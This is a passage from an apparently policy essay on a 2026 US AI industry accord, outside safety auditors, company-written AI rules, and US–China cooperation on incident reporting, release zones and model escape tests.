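The outside auditor is the most important addition, because developers otherwise judge their own safety work. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits that covered quite different things. Lee and Hedlin think an industry body or a government agency should choose and pay the auditors, so that they don't depend on the companies they judge.

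The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report of 3 December, describes an agreement to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor but may not learn what the auditor found, because the accord sends the findings to the board rather than to the public or a regulator.

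The accord is not governance by the definition above, because it binds only its signatories and nobody can enforce it, but it could lead to governance. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that Illinois already has a law on safety audits and that California has just created a process for validating AI auditors. If the six companies work out how to audit a frontier developer, lawmakers will probably adopt some of their methods.

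Extending the arrangement to China would be harder. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China can't accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. But an auditor checking whether a company's monitoring works needs access to its logs and staff more than its weights. DeepSeek could hire a Chinese auditor to work through the same checklist as OpenAI's auditor, and both companies could publish a summary. Such audits would fit the "AI safety in parallel" that Sheehan (2026) recommends as modest and pragmatic in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. The obstacle is that the six companies haven't published a checklist that others could use.

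### Should companies be writing rules at all?

Nobody elected Sam Altman or DeepSeek's founder, but a rule about which risks are acceptable affects people who will never use their products. Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." In November several governments declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), which gives companies a role in managing them but not final authority.

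How much legitimacy a company needs depends on what it is doing. It can warn a competitor or publish a test without a mandate, but deciding who may release a model requires one that only a public authority can give. Public authorities can also fall short on legitimacy. In June Trump ordered a framework for voluntary government reviews of frontier models, but in August the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A coalition of organisations then asked for its release and argued that the public must be able to oversee such reviews (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). A test that companies write in the open would be easier to challenge than a review whose terms are secret.

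Companies may also write rules that suit themselves. The secret framework shows how easily this can happen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the White House meeting about the framework, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. Critics call Amodei's slowdown plan a cartel for much the same reason.

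Between rival countries, a biased rule could look reasonable. Suppose American developers proposed that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model from all its users. Anthropic could comply easily, but DeepSeek can't recall published weights, so the rule would in effect ban it from publishing them. That might be justified for a sufficiently dangerous model, but DeepSeek would have good reason to distrust the rule if only companies with closed models had written it. The remedy is to include open-weight developers and outside experts from the first draft, publish the drafts, and keep any required tests cheap enough for a small company to run.

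Another worry is that private promises give governments an excuse to do nothing. The American record supports this. Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and three years later Trump asked for another voluntary text instead of a law. However, state laws on transparency and incident reports did follow the 2023 promises, so voluntary commitments don't always prevent legislation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) presents the voluntary approach more favourably, as a path to a standard for self-regulation, though with questions still open. The accord only acknowledges that a law might make sense. Companies that want to answer the objection about government inaction could ask Congress to replace the accord with a law by a certain date.

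Countries without frontier developers would have the least say. A preliminary report by a UN scientific panel, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. When the UN consulted on its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July with all 193 member states, governments' top priority was help building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. A standard written by Google and Alibaba would therefore probably leave out the help that many governments want most.

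These countries can also be victims, as Australia was. Kerry and colleagues recommend giving poorer countries, their companies and their civil society better access to standards bodies, which would make the standards more legitimate. Wider access costs money and slows the work down. A cheaper start would be to send incident notices to every affected country, not just to Washington and Beijing.

### Can the companies keep their word?

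Chinese developers can't act independently of their state. Regulators can delay a model, and a developer that shares its findings abroad has to consider how officials will react. American developers have less freedom than they used to. Trump's June order asks them to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Compliance is voluntary, but a memorandum he signed three days later orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company with large federal contracts may hesitate to promise DeepSeek or anyone else that it will refuse certain uses.

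State involvement limits what companies can promise, but it doesn't make their cooperation worthless. Some members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) are state-owned, and they still review each other's plants. State approval can also help, because a Chinese ministry may make a test it likes compulsory for every developer in China.

Chinese developers also seem to have some room for initiative. Z.ai (Zhipu) and the safety group Concordia AI are developing a framework that sorts models into three zones, which Lee and Hedlin consider a possible template. Green models are safe to publish in full. The developer releases yellow models in stages, limits access to approved researchers, or keeps the weights on its own servers while it evaluates them. It withholds red models until they have been reviewed. Z.ai may be acting ahead of rules it expects, since officials have been discussing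 restrictions on release. But a developer of open-weight models in any country could adopt the same zones if someone defines the boundary between yellow and red.

Companies can also abandon promises when a government objects or when keeping them helps a competitor. Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause, partly because of its competitors. A promise between an American and a Chinese company would have to withstand both pressures.

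China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* gives a more hopeful example. Climate cooperation between the two countries depended on support from their leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew it in his first term. Research cooperation on AI governance never had such support, so there was less to withdraw. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of dialogue since October 2019. But a think tank risks little by joining a dialogue, whereas a developer that delays a model may lose customers. The example is good evidence that low-risk exchanges can outlast a hostile government, but it provides little evidence about whether a company would keep a promise that lost it customers.

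Companies keep promises more reliably when doing so is profitable. On 5 October 2026, Qualcomm and Huawei announced a multi-year agreement to license each other's patents in 5G, computing, AI and networking, even though Huawei is on the Entity List. An agent credential that brings in customers could be similarly stable, but an escape test that only delays releases would need a law or an important buyer to require it.

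### What needs permission?

Companies in either country can take several steps without an agreement with a competitor. A developer can publish its escape test, name a contact for findings from abroad, commit to a deadline for disclosing incidents, release its auditor's checklist with a summary of the findings, and take part in open standards work on agents. A cloud company can refuse to sell models that fail a public test. Chinese developers would still have to follow their country's rules on vulnerabilities.

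More ambitious steps depend on the company's own government. An American developer needs a licence to send some unpublished findings to Zhipu, and would be unwise to let a Chinese evaluator test an unreleased model without asking the US government. A Chinese developer would need the Chinese government's approval to send an undisclosed vulnerability to a foreign competitor whose product isn't affected. Only a government can protect companies that report their own mistakes, or make a voluntary test mandatory for companies that refuse it.

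Washington and Beijing have to agree on what counts as an incident, how quickly each must tell the other about one, and whether officials may forward a company's report to its competitors across the border. Each government can make the escape test compulsory for its own developers without a treaty. But neither can find out alone whether the other enforces it, so each would have to let someone from the other side see how its inspectors work.
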